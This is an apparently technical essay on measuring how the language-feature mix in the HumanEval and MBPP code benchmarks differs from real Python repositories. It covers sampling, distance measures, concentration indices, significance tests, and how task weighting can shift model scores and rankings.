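| Variable | Four variables; perhaps also three uses of numbers and two strings | 4 to 9 |
| Function | Definition, parameter, return | 3 |
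| Data Structure | Dictionary created and updated; perhaps also two tuples (fixed groups of values) | 2 to 4 |
| String Manipulation | `split` and the percent sign | 2 |
| Loop | `for`; perhaps also going through a sequence | 1 or 2 |
| Exception Handling | `try` with its `except` | 1 |
| Total | | 18 to 26 |

The KU count handles the percent sign correctly because a reader can see that it formats text. But the total depends on how one reads the list. Exception Handling has a count of 1 under either reading, but its share is 5.6% when the other counts are lowest and 3.8% when they are highest. Neither reading is a mistake. A comparison is still fair if the counter reads the list the same way for benchmark tasks and repository files, which is easier to guarantee with fixed rules than with a language model.

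The way a benchmark stores its reference solutions can also affect the count. HumanEval's data file keeps the function's first line in the prompt and stores only the body as the solution, while MBPP stores the whole function. Counting features in the stored solutions alone therefore misses the function definitions and parameters in HumanEval. This may explain why Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues found that the Function KU had a share of 18.1% in MBPP but 4.0% in HumanEval, even though tasks in both ask for a function. Joining each HumanEval prompt to its solution before counting avoids the problem.

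### Choosing the repositories

GitHub hosts millions of Python projects, including homework, abandoned experiments and copies of other projects. To select real software, researchers most often use the number of stars, which users give to projects they like.

Dyer and Chauhan sorted Python projects by stars and downloaded 101,648 of them. A sample this large includes projects that aren't famous. In a slightly later version of the dataset, with 104,424 projects, the median project had 59 stars and the least popular had 24, according to *An Exploratory Study of Ad Hoc Parsers in Python* (2023). A sample of only the top 100 projects would be much less typical.

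Selecting repositories by stars favors popular projects, which are not necessarily typical. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019) examines an earlier study that selected projects this way. That study's sample included 18 variants of the Bitcoin software, a teaching collection of PHP snippets and a TypeScript project with no runnable code. The paper argues that plain random sampling is no better because GitHub has too many duplicates and throwaway projects. It recommends choosing projects by hand for samples of fewer than 1,000.

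A common compromise is to set minimum requirements and then sample at random. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026) required at least 100 stars, 100 commits and one commit in 2026, and excluded copies that GitHub marks as forks. It then drew 10,000 projects at random from the 116,013 that remained, which covered many languages. The median project in the sample had 211 stars, so the random draw kept the most popular projects from dominating.

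Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues started with the 46 Python projects in RepoReapers, a list of well-engineered projects that other researchers published in 2017. Of these, 15 were from organisations and 31 were utilities. They kept all 15 organisation projects and 15 randomly chosen utilities, then downloaded the code as it stood on November 10, 2024. The 30 projects contain 7,573 Python files. Using a hand-checked list keeps out homework and toy projects, but this one also leaves out any project that began after 2017, even though the downloaded code is more recent.

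Thirty projects is also a small sample for measuring rare features. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of project and concluded that their KU distributions were consistent. But the median share of File Handling was 0.73% in the organisations' projects and 1.41% in the utilities. The researchers had only 15 projects in each group and used a strict threshold because they ran 20 tests, so only a large and regular difference would have counted as significant.

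The Python Package Index, from which programmers install libraries, is another source of widely used code. *How to search 5,000 Python projects* (hugovk.dev, 2022) describes how to download the most popular packages, which took 27 minutes for 4,748 of them. Nearly all of these are libraries and tools for programmers, so a corpus built from them would under-represent finished applications such as web sites.

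### Copies, generated files and tests

Programmers often copy files between projects, and each copy adds to the count. Dyer and Chauhan removed 1,289,982 duplicate Python files, or 14.26% of the total. They treated two files as duplicates if their syntax trees were identical, which ignores differences in comments and spacing but would have missed a copy with even one renamed variable.

Copies can make up nearly all the apparent uses of a rare feature. The hugovk.dev post reports a search of the popular packages for `LegacyInterpolation`, an outdated part of Python's library for reading settings files. The search found 32 matching lines in 12 projects, but no ordinary program that used the feature. Eleven of the lines are in a package that republishes the library itself, 20 are in copied stubs (files that list a library's contents for code-checking tools), and one is in a code checker's list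 of names.

Some of those stubs were in folders where a testing tool had installed other people's packages, and the programmers had published them by accident. A researcher should exclude such folders, and any that hold bundled copies of libraries, before counting.

Files generated by programs are another problem. The longest file in Dyer and Chauhan's data has 858,430 statements, about as many as 22,000 files of median length, and must have been generated. A few such files could noticeably change the share of any construct they repeat. Setting a maximum file length is a crude but effective remedy.

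Test files are harder to decide about because people write them as part of normal programming work. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues kept them after finding that removing them didn't change the proportions of KUs, but excluded `__init__.py` files, which often contain only imports. The result for tests might not hold for a longer list of features. The `assert` statement, for example, is common in Python tests and isn't one of the KU capabilities.

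Whatever the counting rules, other people need enough information to repeat the count. They need to know the parser's version because the grammar behind the syntax tree can change with each Python release, according to the Python documentation's *ast* page. *SWHForest* lets users export a small file that records the search query, the versions of the tools and grammar, and the exact list of source files.

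### All the code or the typical project

A few of Dyer and Chauhan's projects are far larger than the rest. The mean is 145,678 statements per project, but the median is 4,906, and three-quarters of the projects have fewer than 27,000. These figures evidently include every saved version of each file, since multiplying the mean number of syntax-tree nodes per project by the number of projects gives the 106 billion nodes in the full history. One would normally count features only in the latest version, because otherwise an unchanged loop is counted again each time someone edits another part of the file.

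With sizes this uneven, it matters how one combines the projects. Suppose a corpus consists of three.

| Project | Uses of all features | Uses of exception handling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| B | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| C | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Pooled | 103,000 | 1,160 | 1.1% |

Pooling all the code gives a share of 1.1%, which almost entirely reflects project A. The median of the three projects' shares is 5%, and the mean is 4%. A benchmark with a 3% share would therefore have too much exception handling compared with the pooled share, but too little compared with the median or mean.

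Pooling is the right choice for describing a randomly chosen piece of existing code. The median is better for describing a typical project, and it keeps one huge project from dominating the result. But the median is zero for any feature that fewer than half of the projects use, even if those projects use it heavily.

Medians also don't have to add up to 100%. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues used the median share of each KU across their 30 projects, and the 20 medians add up to about 97.5%. One should divide each median by that total before comparing them with a benchmark's distribution. For the benchmarks, the researchers pooled all the tasks, so a long reference solution counted for more than a short one.

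### Uses or presence

The unit of counting affected how uneven the distribution of Java features looked. The unit matters even more when comparing repositories with a benchmark, because tasks and repository files differ so much in length.

Presence per file is a misleading measure for comparing short tasks with whole files, because longer code has more chances to contain a feature. Suppose a feature appears on average once in every 100 statements and its uses are scattered at random. The chance of finding it at least once in n statements is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 5% for a solution of five statements and 63% for a file of 100 statements, the average in Dyer and Chauhan's data. The feature would seem thirteen times as common in real code, even though its share of statements is the same.

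Presence per function, such as the percentage of functions that contain a loop, is a fairer way to compare a benchmark with real projects, since a HumanEval or MBPP task is usually one function. But real functions also vary in length, and counting only within functions would miss most imports, which usually come at the top of a file, and most classes, which contain functions rather than sit inside them.

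Counting uses avoids the problem of length, but it includes every repetition. A sensible approach is to store separate counts for each function or file, as Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues did for each task and file. One can then calculate shares, presence per file and presence per project from the same data and check whether the conclusion depends on the unit.

It isn't always clear what a published total counts. Dyer and Chauhan describe their figures for individual features as numbers of uses, including 1,405,144 for `for` loops. Their data has about 3.7 million current files with an average of 100 statements each, so this would be one loop for every 260 statements, compared with one for every 33 in the textbook programs. Perhaps their query counted each file containing a `for` loop only once. Anyone using the figures as a reference should rerun the query first.

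### A solution is only one way to solve the task

For benchmarks, all these counts describe the reference solution, which is only one of several correct answers. If the score-reading function above checked each line with an `if` statement instead of using `try`, that code would count towards Condition rather than Exception Handling.

Programmers' habits affect feature counts in both repositories and benchmarks, but repositories average over many more people. A benchmark's reference solutions may reflect the preferences of only a few people. If they preferred loops, the benchmark will seem to have few comprehensions, even if half of the models' answers use them.

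To find out which features a task requires, one can collect many different answers that pass its tests and count the features in all of them. If every passing answer has a loop or a comprehension, the task probably requires some form of repetition. If only a tenth of them use exception handling, it is optional. This is easy to do for HumanEval and MBPP, because models can generate hundreds of answers to each task and running the tests shows which are correct. The answers would still favor features the models tend to use, so it helps to use several models and to ask for solutions that avoid a particular feature. One passing answer without the feature is enough to show that the tests don't require it.

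## Measuring how far a benchmark departs from real code

Researchers can compare a benchmark's feature shares with those of real projects by listing the differences, calculating a single distance, measuring how concentrated feature use is, or running a statistical test. These methods don't all agree for HumanEval and MBPP. The differences and distances show a clear mismatch, mostly because the benchmarks have no classes and almost no exception handling. The published concentration figures partly reflect how short the tasks are, and the main study's statistical test is poorly suited to the question.

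### The shares in two benchmarks and 30 projects

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's counts to calculate the share of each of their 20 knowledge units (KUs). HumanEval and MBPP contain the same ten of the 20. The project figures in the table are medians across the 30 projects.

| Knowledge unit | Projects (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 29.06 | 40.21 | 36.89 |
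| Variable | 21.89 | 26.30 | 26.35 |
| Function | 10.73 | 4.02 | 18.14 |
| Condition | 10.20 | 13.57 | 7.73 |
| Object-Oriented Programming | 8.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | 5.25 | 8.13 | 6.39 |
| Exception Handling | 4.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| String Manipulation | 2.24 | 2.35 | 0.84 |
| Networking | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Data Structure | 1.20 | 4.55 | 2.83 |
| File Handling | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Decorators | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
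| Comprehension | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Anonymous Function | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Database, Concurrency, Serialization, Context Managers, Closures and Generators together | 1.53 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the missing knowledge units (KUs), ten of 20, gives every KU the same weight, although Object-Oriented Programming is over 150 times as common in the projects as Closures. The ten missing KUs account for only about 13% of the uses in real code, and Object-Oriented Programming alone makes up nearly two-thirds of that 13%. The count also depends on how broad each KU is. Splitting Object-Oriented Programming into classes, inheritance and methods would add two more missing categories without changing the benchmark.

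Exception Handling counts as present in HumanEval, even though it appears to be used only twice among 2,042 uses of language features. These counts are inferred from the published percentages. If HumanEval used features in the same proportions as the real projects, it would use Exception Handling about 84 times.

### Total variation

The simplest single number for the mismatch is the *total variation distance*. Let pᵢ be the share of feature i in the projects and qᵢ its share in the benchmark, both written as fractions. Then

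TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where the sum runs over all the features. It is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no feature in common. The factor of one half is there because every excess in one feature has a matching shortage elsewhere, and the sum counts both.

With the project medians rescaled to add up to 100%, the total variation distance from the projects is 0.24 for HumanEval and 0.21 for MBPP. About 24% of the feature uses in HumanEval would therefore have to move to a different KU to match the projects' shares.

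Total variation is easy to explain, but it ignores the relative size of each change. Exception Handling falls from 4.1% in the projects to 0.1% in HumanEval, and Variable rises from 22.5% to 26.3%. Both changes are about four percentage points, so they count about equally, even though exception handling is nearly absent from HumanEval and the share of variables is only slightly higher than in the projects.

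### Kullback-Leibler divergence and the problem of zeros

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is based on ratios between shares instead of differences:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

P is a feature's share in the real projects, and Q is its share in the benchmark. For each feature, we take the logarithm of P/Q and multiply it by P. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

This formula divides by zero when the benchmark lacks a feature. The divergence is then infinite, as *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes. It is infinite for both HumanEval and MBPP, and would be even if Closures were the only KU missing.

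Swapping P and Q gives a finite result here, 0.37 bits for HumanEval, because the projects use every KU and a KU missing from the benchmark adds nothing to the sum. The swapped measure is therefore of little use for finding gaps in a benchmark.

Another common remedy is *smoothing*, which replaces each zero with a small positive number. *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy* (2025), which compares the syntax trees of programs, does this for one of its scores. But the result depends on the number chosen. If 0.01% replaces each of HumanEval's zeros, the divergence of the projects from HumanEval is 1.19 bits, while 0.0001% gives 2.05 bits for the same code.

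### Jensen-Shannon distance

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the zeros by comparing each set of shares with the average of the two. Let mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2, and call these averages M. Then

JS divergence = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

and the *Jensen-Shannon distance* is its square root. An average is zero only if both shares are zero, so the formula never divides a positive share by zero. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence and the distance both run from 0 to 1.

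Object-Oriented Programming has a rescaled share of 0.084 in the projects and 0 in HumanEval, so the average of the two is 0.042. The ratio of the real share to the average is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The KU therefore adds ½ × 0.084 × 1, or 0.042, to the divergence. Any feature that a benchmark lacks adds half of its share in real code to the divergence.

The square root makes the measure behave like an ordinary distance. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that it is a *metric*, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. But the square root also makes small divergences look bigger. A distance of 0.335 corresponds to a divergence of only 0.112, so it doesn't mean that a third of the benchmark is wrong.

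Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues reported Jensen-Shannon distances from the projects of 0.335 for HumanEval and 0.319 for MBPP. Reproducing these figures requires base-2 logarithms. The *jensenshannon* function in Python's SciPy library uses natural logarithms by default, which gives HumanEval a distance of 0.28 and lowers the largest possible distance from 1 to 0.83. Some authors use "JSD" for the divergence and others for its square root, the distance, so a published JSD of 0.11 and one of 0.34 might describe the same mismatch.

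### What HumanEval's distance consists of

Recomputing the distances from the table gives 0.336 for HumanEval and 0.320 for MBPP. Rounding could explain the small differences from the published values. The paper lists the project share for Generators as 0.05% in one table and 0.14% in another, and using 0.14% raises HumanEval's distance to 0.337.

The divergence is a sum over features, so we can calculate how much each feature contributes. Altmann, Dias and Gerlach (2016) did this for the words in large collections of books and scientific papers in *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts*, and found that words within a particular range of frequencies dominate the result. The next table splits HumanEval's divergence by feature and, for comparison, does the same for the total variation.

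| Knowledge units | Part of total variation | Part of Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The ten missing KUs | 27% | 57% |
| Exception Handling | 8% | 16% |
| Function | 15% | 11% |
| Data Structure | 7% | 6% |
| Operators and Variable | 30% | 6% |
| Condition and Loop | 12% | 3% |
| String Manipulation, Comprehension and Anonymous Function | 1% | 1% |

Object-Oriented Programming accounts for 37% of the divergence, and together with Exception Handling it accounts for over half. Operators and Variable have the most visible surplus in the published shares, a combined 15.6 percentage points, but they contribute only 6% of the divergence because they are common in both HumanEval and real repositories. Adding classes and error handling to HumanEval would therefore reduce the divergence much more than removing arithmetic would.

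The split also shows which counting errors would matter. For example, the Function count probably missed the first lines of HumanEval's functions. If adding them back gave two more uses per task, one for the definition and one for the parameters, the Function share would rise from 4.0% to 17.3%, close to MBPP's 18.1%. That would be a large change for one KU, but HumanEval's overall distance would fall only from 0.336 to about 0.31.

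Errors in counting operators would matter even less. If the detector missed classes in the benchmark, the effect would be serious, but HumanEval's solutions are short enough to check by hand.

### Is 0.335 a large distance?

A distance between 0 and 1 has no natural threshold for "too far", so it needs a point of comparison, such as the distance between different kinds of real project. The published medians for the 15 projects from organisations and the 15 utilities are about 0.06 apart, so HumanEval is more than five times that far from the projects.

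That comparison understates how much individual projects vary, because a median evens out their differences. A fairer one would calculate the distance between each project and the median of the other 29. If those distances were mostly around 0.1, HumanEval would be clearly unusual, but if several were above 0.3, it would differ from typical code no more than some real programs do. The published table has only medians, so this calculation requires the data for individual projects.

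HumanEval and MBPP are also about 0.22 apart, although they contain the same ten KUs. Three-quarters of the divergence between them comes from the Function KU, so much of the apparent difference between the two benchmarks may come from how their files store the answers.

A sample also differs from its source by chance. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the resulting bias and shows that small samples make the estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence too large on average. For 2,042 feature uses drawn independently at random from code with the projects' feature shares, the expected distance would be about 0.04 rather than zero.

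Feature uses come in groups because one task needs several related features, and this grouping makes chance differences larger. In the extreme case, all the uses in a task would be of the same feature, and HumanEval would amount to 164 independent draws. Chance alone would then produce an expected distance of about 0.14. HumanEval's distance is more than twice that, so chance is a poor explanation for it even in that case.

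### Concentration across features

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues also concluded that KU use is more skewed in benchmarks than in real projects. "Skewed" can mean that a few features account for most of the uses or that all the uses of one feature occur in a few tasks, and the two need separate measurements.

The *Gini index*, best known as a measure of income inequality, works for both. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (Vila and Saulo, 2025) defines it as the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen values, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all values are equal and close to 1 when one value in a long list is positive and the rest are zero.

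The Gini index of the 20 KU shares measures concentration across features. It is 0.71 for the projects and 0.81 for each benchmark, out of a maximum of 0.95 for 20 categories. Real code is therefore also very uneven, as one would expect from its grammar. Part of the gap comes from the KUs missing from the benchmarks. Among the ten KUs that the benchmarks contain, the index is 0.57 for the projects and 0.63 for each benchmark.

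The Gini index is a poor measure of whether a benchmark matches real code, because it doesn't depend on which features are common. If a benchmark had the same feature shares as the projects, but with Operators and Closures swapped, Closures would make up 29% of its feature uses and Operators 0.05%. Its Gini index would still be 0.71, the same as the projects', but its Jensen-Shannon distance from them would be 0.54.

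### Concentration within one feature

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues report Gini indices for individual KUs. The index for Exception Handling is 0.32 in the projects and above 0.85 in both benchmarks. For String Manipulation, it is 0.27 in the projects and also above 0.85 in both benchmarks. They interpret the gap as evidence that these KUs are confined to a handful of tasks in the benchmarks but spread out in real code.

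Files and projects are much longer than benchmark tasks, and splitting the same code into smaller pieces raises a feature's Gini index, because more of the pieces don't contain the feature.

A simple model shows how large this effect is. Suppose a feature's uses fall at random through the code, at the same rate everywhere. The number of uses in a piece of code then follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of independent random events. If the mean number of uses per piece is λ, the Gini index, according to Vila and Saulo, is

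G = e^(−2λ) [I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)]

where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most mathematical software can calculate. If a task has 0.05 uses on average, G is 0.95. If a file is 40 times as long and so has an average of 2, G is 0.39.

| Mean uses per piece of code | Gini index from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.32 |

The programmers in this model have the same habits in the tasks as in the files, yet the gap in the index is as large as the published one. Vila and Saulo also show that the usual sample estimate of the index is biased for Poisson counts, but with 164 tasks the bias is far smaller than this gap.

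HumanEval's high Gini index for Exception Handling reflects only how rare the feature is. It is used twice in 164 tasks, so the index is 0.988 if the uses are in different tasks and 0.994 if they are in the same one. String Manipulation, with about 48 uses, would have an index of at least 0.71 however evenly those uses were spread.

Criminologists have the same problem when they measure how concentrated crime is in a city with more addresses than crimes. Bernasco and Steenbeek, in *More Places than Crimes*, propose a corrected Gini index. It compares the actual distribution with the most even one possible for that number of crimes, instead of with perfect equality. By this standard, a language feature used twice, in two different tasks, would have a concentration of zero.

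The paper doesn't specify whether the index for projects is calculated across files or across whole projects. An index of 0.32 would be surprisingly low for files, because their lengths vary so much. In Dyer and Chauhan's data, the mean length of a Python file is 100 statements and the median is about 39. If file lengths are lognormally distributed with that mean and median, the index for length alone is about 0.67. The 0.32 may therefore describe the 30 projects, which would make the difference in size even greater.

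A fair comparison needs pieces of equal size. One can cut the repository files into functions, or combine randomly chosen tasks into groups about as long as a file. An index well above the Poisson value for the same mean would then show that the uses cluster.

### What significance tests can show

Researchers often add a significance test to check whether a difference could be due to chance. For counts, a common choice is the *chi-square test*, which compares the observed number of uses of a feature with the number expected if the feature had the same share in both bodies of code. The test assumes that each use is independent of the others.

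In code, as in ordinary text, one use of a feature or word is not independent of the next. *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015) found that the frequencies of individual words vary much more than independent use would predict. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from British fiction. Male authors used the name Matilda 408 times and female authors 169 times, or 56.7 and 20.2 times per million words. The chi-square test gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by male authors are in a single text, and a test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

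The chi-squared test often flags differences between corpora that are due to chance. In *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, Bestgen (2014) randomly shuffled texts among five collections of English from different countries 10,000 times, so that any differences between the shuffled collections were due to chance. At the significance threshold used, only about ten shuffles should have produced any significant words. All 10,000 did, with an average of 170 significant words each, even after a filter removed words that occurred in too few parts of a collection.

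A single project can use one kind of `with` statement hundreds of times, as Neutron does. A chi-square test would treat each use as separate evidence about Python programmers, but the uses mostly reflect one team's habits.

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues used the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* instead of the chi-square test to compare the 20 pairs of KU shares. The test calculates the difference within each pair, ranks the 20 differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The result is significant if one total is much larger than the other.

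The test therefore detects a general tendency in one direction, such as benchmark shares being mostly higher. Feature shares can hardly show such a tendency, because they add up to 100% in the benchmark and nearly 100% in the projects. If the share of Operators is 11 points higher in the benchmark, the shares of the other KUs must be about 11 points lower in total. In the imaginary benchmark that swaps the shares of Operators and Closures, the two differences are equal and opposite, so the test would not detect the mismatch.

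For HumanEval, the ranks of the positive differences add up to 92 and those of the negative ones to 118, a gap that chance alone would often produce (p ≈ 0.63). For MBPP, the totals are 87 and 123 (p ≈ 0.50). Both p-values are far above the study's threshold of 0.025, yet the paper reports that both benchmarks differ significantly from the projects. The published shares clearly show a difference, but they don't support the claim that it is statistically significant.

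This matters because the same study later treats a non-significant result as a sign that its enlarged benchmarks match real code. The original benchmarks would already have passed that test on the published shares. Even a well-chosen test can't show a match by failing to find a difference, since a small sample can hide a large difference. Showing a match requires setting an acceptable distance in advance and then showing that the actual distance is very likely smaller.

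Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, objects to all significance tests on collections of texts because such collections don't meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a whole language. The objection applies to code too. The 30 projects came from a hand-checked list rather than a random sample of all Python software, so no test can show that they represent it. It is still useful to know how much the result depends on which 30 projects were included.

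### Resampling whole projects and tasks

The best way to find that out is to resample whole projects, because that is how the researchers collected the code. They chose projects, and each one brought thousands of related feature uses with it. The same reasoning applies to tasks in a benchmark. The procedure, called a *bootstrap*, has four steps:

1. Draw 30 projects at random from the 30, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
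2. Draw 164 tasks from HumanEval's 164 in the same way.
3. Calculate the shares and the distance exactly as for the original data.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the distances.

A narrow range, such as 0.31 to 0.37, would mean that no small group of projects or tasks determines the result. A wide range would mean that more projects are needed. If some projects are closely related, like the parts of OpenStack, it is safer to draw them as one unit. The resampled distances tend to be slightly too large because every redraw adds random differences.

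The same steps can give a range for a single feature's share, which is often more useful than a range for the overall distance. If the share of Networking in the projects ranged from 0.5% to 3%, for example, a benchmark builder would know not to aim for exactly 1.26%.

A permutation test could mislead here because it assumes that the documents in the two collections are similar in size and type. The test shuffles the benchmark tasks and repository files together and measures how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one. It keeps each document whole, which solves the problem with the chi-square test. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) describes this method for texts and advises against using it to compare poems with short stories. Benchmark tasks and repository files differ at least as much, so a significant result might only show that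 files are longer.

### Features missing by luck

A bootstrap can't help with features that a benchmark lacks entirely, because redrawing tasks without classes never produces a task with a class. For these, one can calculate how likely it is that a fair sample would have missed the feature. If a proportion f of realistic tasks need it, the chance that none of n randomly chosen tasks do is

(1 − f)ⁿ

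| Tasks that need the feature | Chance that 164 tasks all lack it | Chance that 974 tasks all lack it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% | 38% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 19% | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 4% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

A benchmark the size of HumanEval could easily miss a feature needed in one task out of 100. If there were ten such features, about two would be missing on average, even from a fair sample. A feature needed in 4% of tasks would be missing from only about one in 800 benchmarks of this size. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the gaps in MBPP, which has 974 tasks.

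If a feature is absent from 164 tasks drawn at random from a source, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.8% of the source's tasks need it. For 974 tasks, the limit is 0.3%.

The proportion f is a share of tasks, while the published figures are shares of uses, and converting between them requires knowing how the uses cluster. If uses were independent, we would expect HumanEval's 2,042 uses to include about one closure, one generator and five context managers. The chance of finding none would be 35% for closures, 35% for generators and 0.5% for context managers.

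About 171 uses of Object-Oriented Programming would be expected in HumanEval. A task that defines a class probably uses several object-oriented features, and this clustering makes it more likely that a benchmark has none. Even if the uses came in groups of ten, though, the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million. A simpler explanation for the absence of classes is that every HumanEval task asks for a single function.

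## How the task mix raises or lowers a score

*PythonSaga* (2024) argues that HumanEval and MBPP can inflate scores because they cover few programming concepts and contain many easy tasks. Easy tasks raise nearly every model's score, but a narrow range of concepts raises a model's score only if that model does worse on the concepts left out.

### The weighting formula

Sort the tasks into groups so that each task belongs to exactly one. Let wᵢ be the fraction of the benchmark's tasks in group i, tᵢ the fraction of such tasks in the *target mix* (the work the score is meant to describe), and aᵢ the model's pass rate in that group. The model's benchmark score is then Σ wᵢaᵢ, and its score on the target mix would be Σ tᵢaᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

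error = Σ (wᵢ − tᵢ) aᵢ

A positive error means the benchmark score is too high. With only two groups, a surplus in one is an equal shortage in the other, so the error is (w₁ − t₁)(a₁ − a₂). The error is zero if either factor is zero. The next table shows three imaginary models on a benchmark with 95% basic tasks and 5% class-based tasks, compared with a target mix of 75% and 25%.

| Pass rate, basic | Pass rate, class-based | Benchmark score | Score on target mix | Error |
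|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.75 | −0.04 |

With three or more groups, errors can also cancel. Suppose a benchmark has 10 percentage points too many loop tasks, 10 too many string puzzles and 20 too few class-based tasks, and a model passes 90%, 50% and 70% of them, respectively. The error in the model's score is 0.09 + 0.05 − 0.14 = 0.

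The error is at most the total variation distance between the two sets of task weights times the gap between the model's scores on its best and worst task groups. For the first model in the table, that limit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the actual error equals it.

The formula assumes that the benchmark's class-based tasks are as hard as class-based work in the target mix. If the model's pass rate on real work in group i is rᵢ rather than aᵢ, the score has a second error, Σ tᵢ(aᵢ − rᵢ). Suppose the first model passes 50% of the benchmark's class-based tasks but would pass only 30% of real ones. Class-based work makes up 25% of the target mix, so this adds 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.05, for a total error of 0.13. Correcting the mix would remove only 0.08 of that.

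Features missing from a benchmark aren't always harder for models, even when they are also rare in real code. There is some evidence that models do worse on rare things. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that code models did between 30% and 254% worse on samples with infrequent labels than on those with frequent ones, across three software engineering tasks (the percentages are presumably relative to the lower score). But those labels aren't language features. When Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues gave seven models new tasks for individual knowledge units (KUs), six of the seven passed 82% or 83% of the tasks on generators, one of the rarest KUs in real projects, while none passed more than 33% of those on exception handling, which is far more common.

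### When two models change places

A skewed mix can also rank the wrong model first. Suppose model A passes 95% of basic tasks and 40% of class-based tasks, while model B passes 88% and 70%.

| Mix of basic and class-based tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.81 | 0.84 |

A leads on the first mix and B on the second. They tie when class-based tasks make up about 19% of the total, because A's 7-point lead on basic tasks then offsets its 30-point deficit on class-based ones. Changing the mix can reverse the ranking only when each model is better on one of the two types of task.

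Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini beat Google's Gemma3 on HumanEval, with a pass@1 of 0.89 to 0.80, but lost by 0.46 to 0.59 on 440 new tasks written for KUs that were missing or nearly missing from the benchmark. On the two sets combined, Gemma3 led by 0.67 to 0.63. Counting each of the 604 tasks once would give Gemma3 0.65 and GPT-4o-mini 0.58, so the published totals must use some other weighting. With these pass rates, GPT-4o-mini would lead on any mix in which the new tasks made up less than about 41% of the total.

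In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) pointed out that counting every prompt equally makes sense only if the prompts are representative of the work one cares about. They reweighted the prompts of four language benchmarks in several ways, and some models moved by as many as five places in a ranking of up to 14. With 100,000 sets of random weights, scores on three of the benchmarks changed by up to 10%. The top two models swapped places in about half of the draws on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, but practically no pair of models swapped places on a news summarisation benchmark.

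The results with random weights are weaker evidence about the task mix than they seem. Weights drawn this way make a score vary by almost exactly its ordinary sampling error. With 1,000 to 1,200 prompts and 100,000 draws, the highest and lowest scores should be roughly 10 points apart even if the prompts had no groups. A different target mix would change the weight of whole groups together, which could affect the score more or less than random weights do.

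*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) finds that 29.5% of model pairs change order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Switching entirely from one subject to another is the most extreme change of mix possible. Smaller changes mostly affect models that were already close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on half of the questions in each of five benchmarks. They kept the questions on which results depended least on a model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, and preserved the balance of subjects and difficulty. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families reversed. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% reversed in four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves with the same balance. In the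 fifth benchmark, the reversal rate for these close pairs was no higher than for random halves.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a condition under which changing the mix of task difficulty cannot reverse the ranking of two models. The study, which included HumanEval and MBPP+, placed each task on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how far tasks would have to move, on average, to match a target distribution. For an even spread of difficulty, that distance was 0.148 for HumanEval and 0.163 for MBPP+. If the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the mix can distort the gap by at most L times the distance. With L = 0.5, a lead of more than 7.4 points on HumanEval would survive a switch to the even spread. L has to be estimated for each pair of models, and the guarantee doesn't cover a change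 in the mix of language features, because two models could differ on classes but not on loops of equal difficulty.

### Feature shares are not score weights

Each HumanEval task counts once toward the score, however many operators its reference solution has. Operators therefore don't necessarily determine 40% of the score, even though they make up 40% of the feature uses. Nearly every task uses operators, so nearly the whole score depends on them to some extent, as it would with almost any set of real programming tasks.

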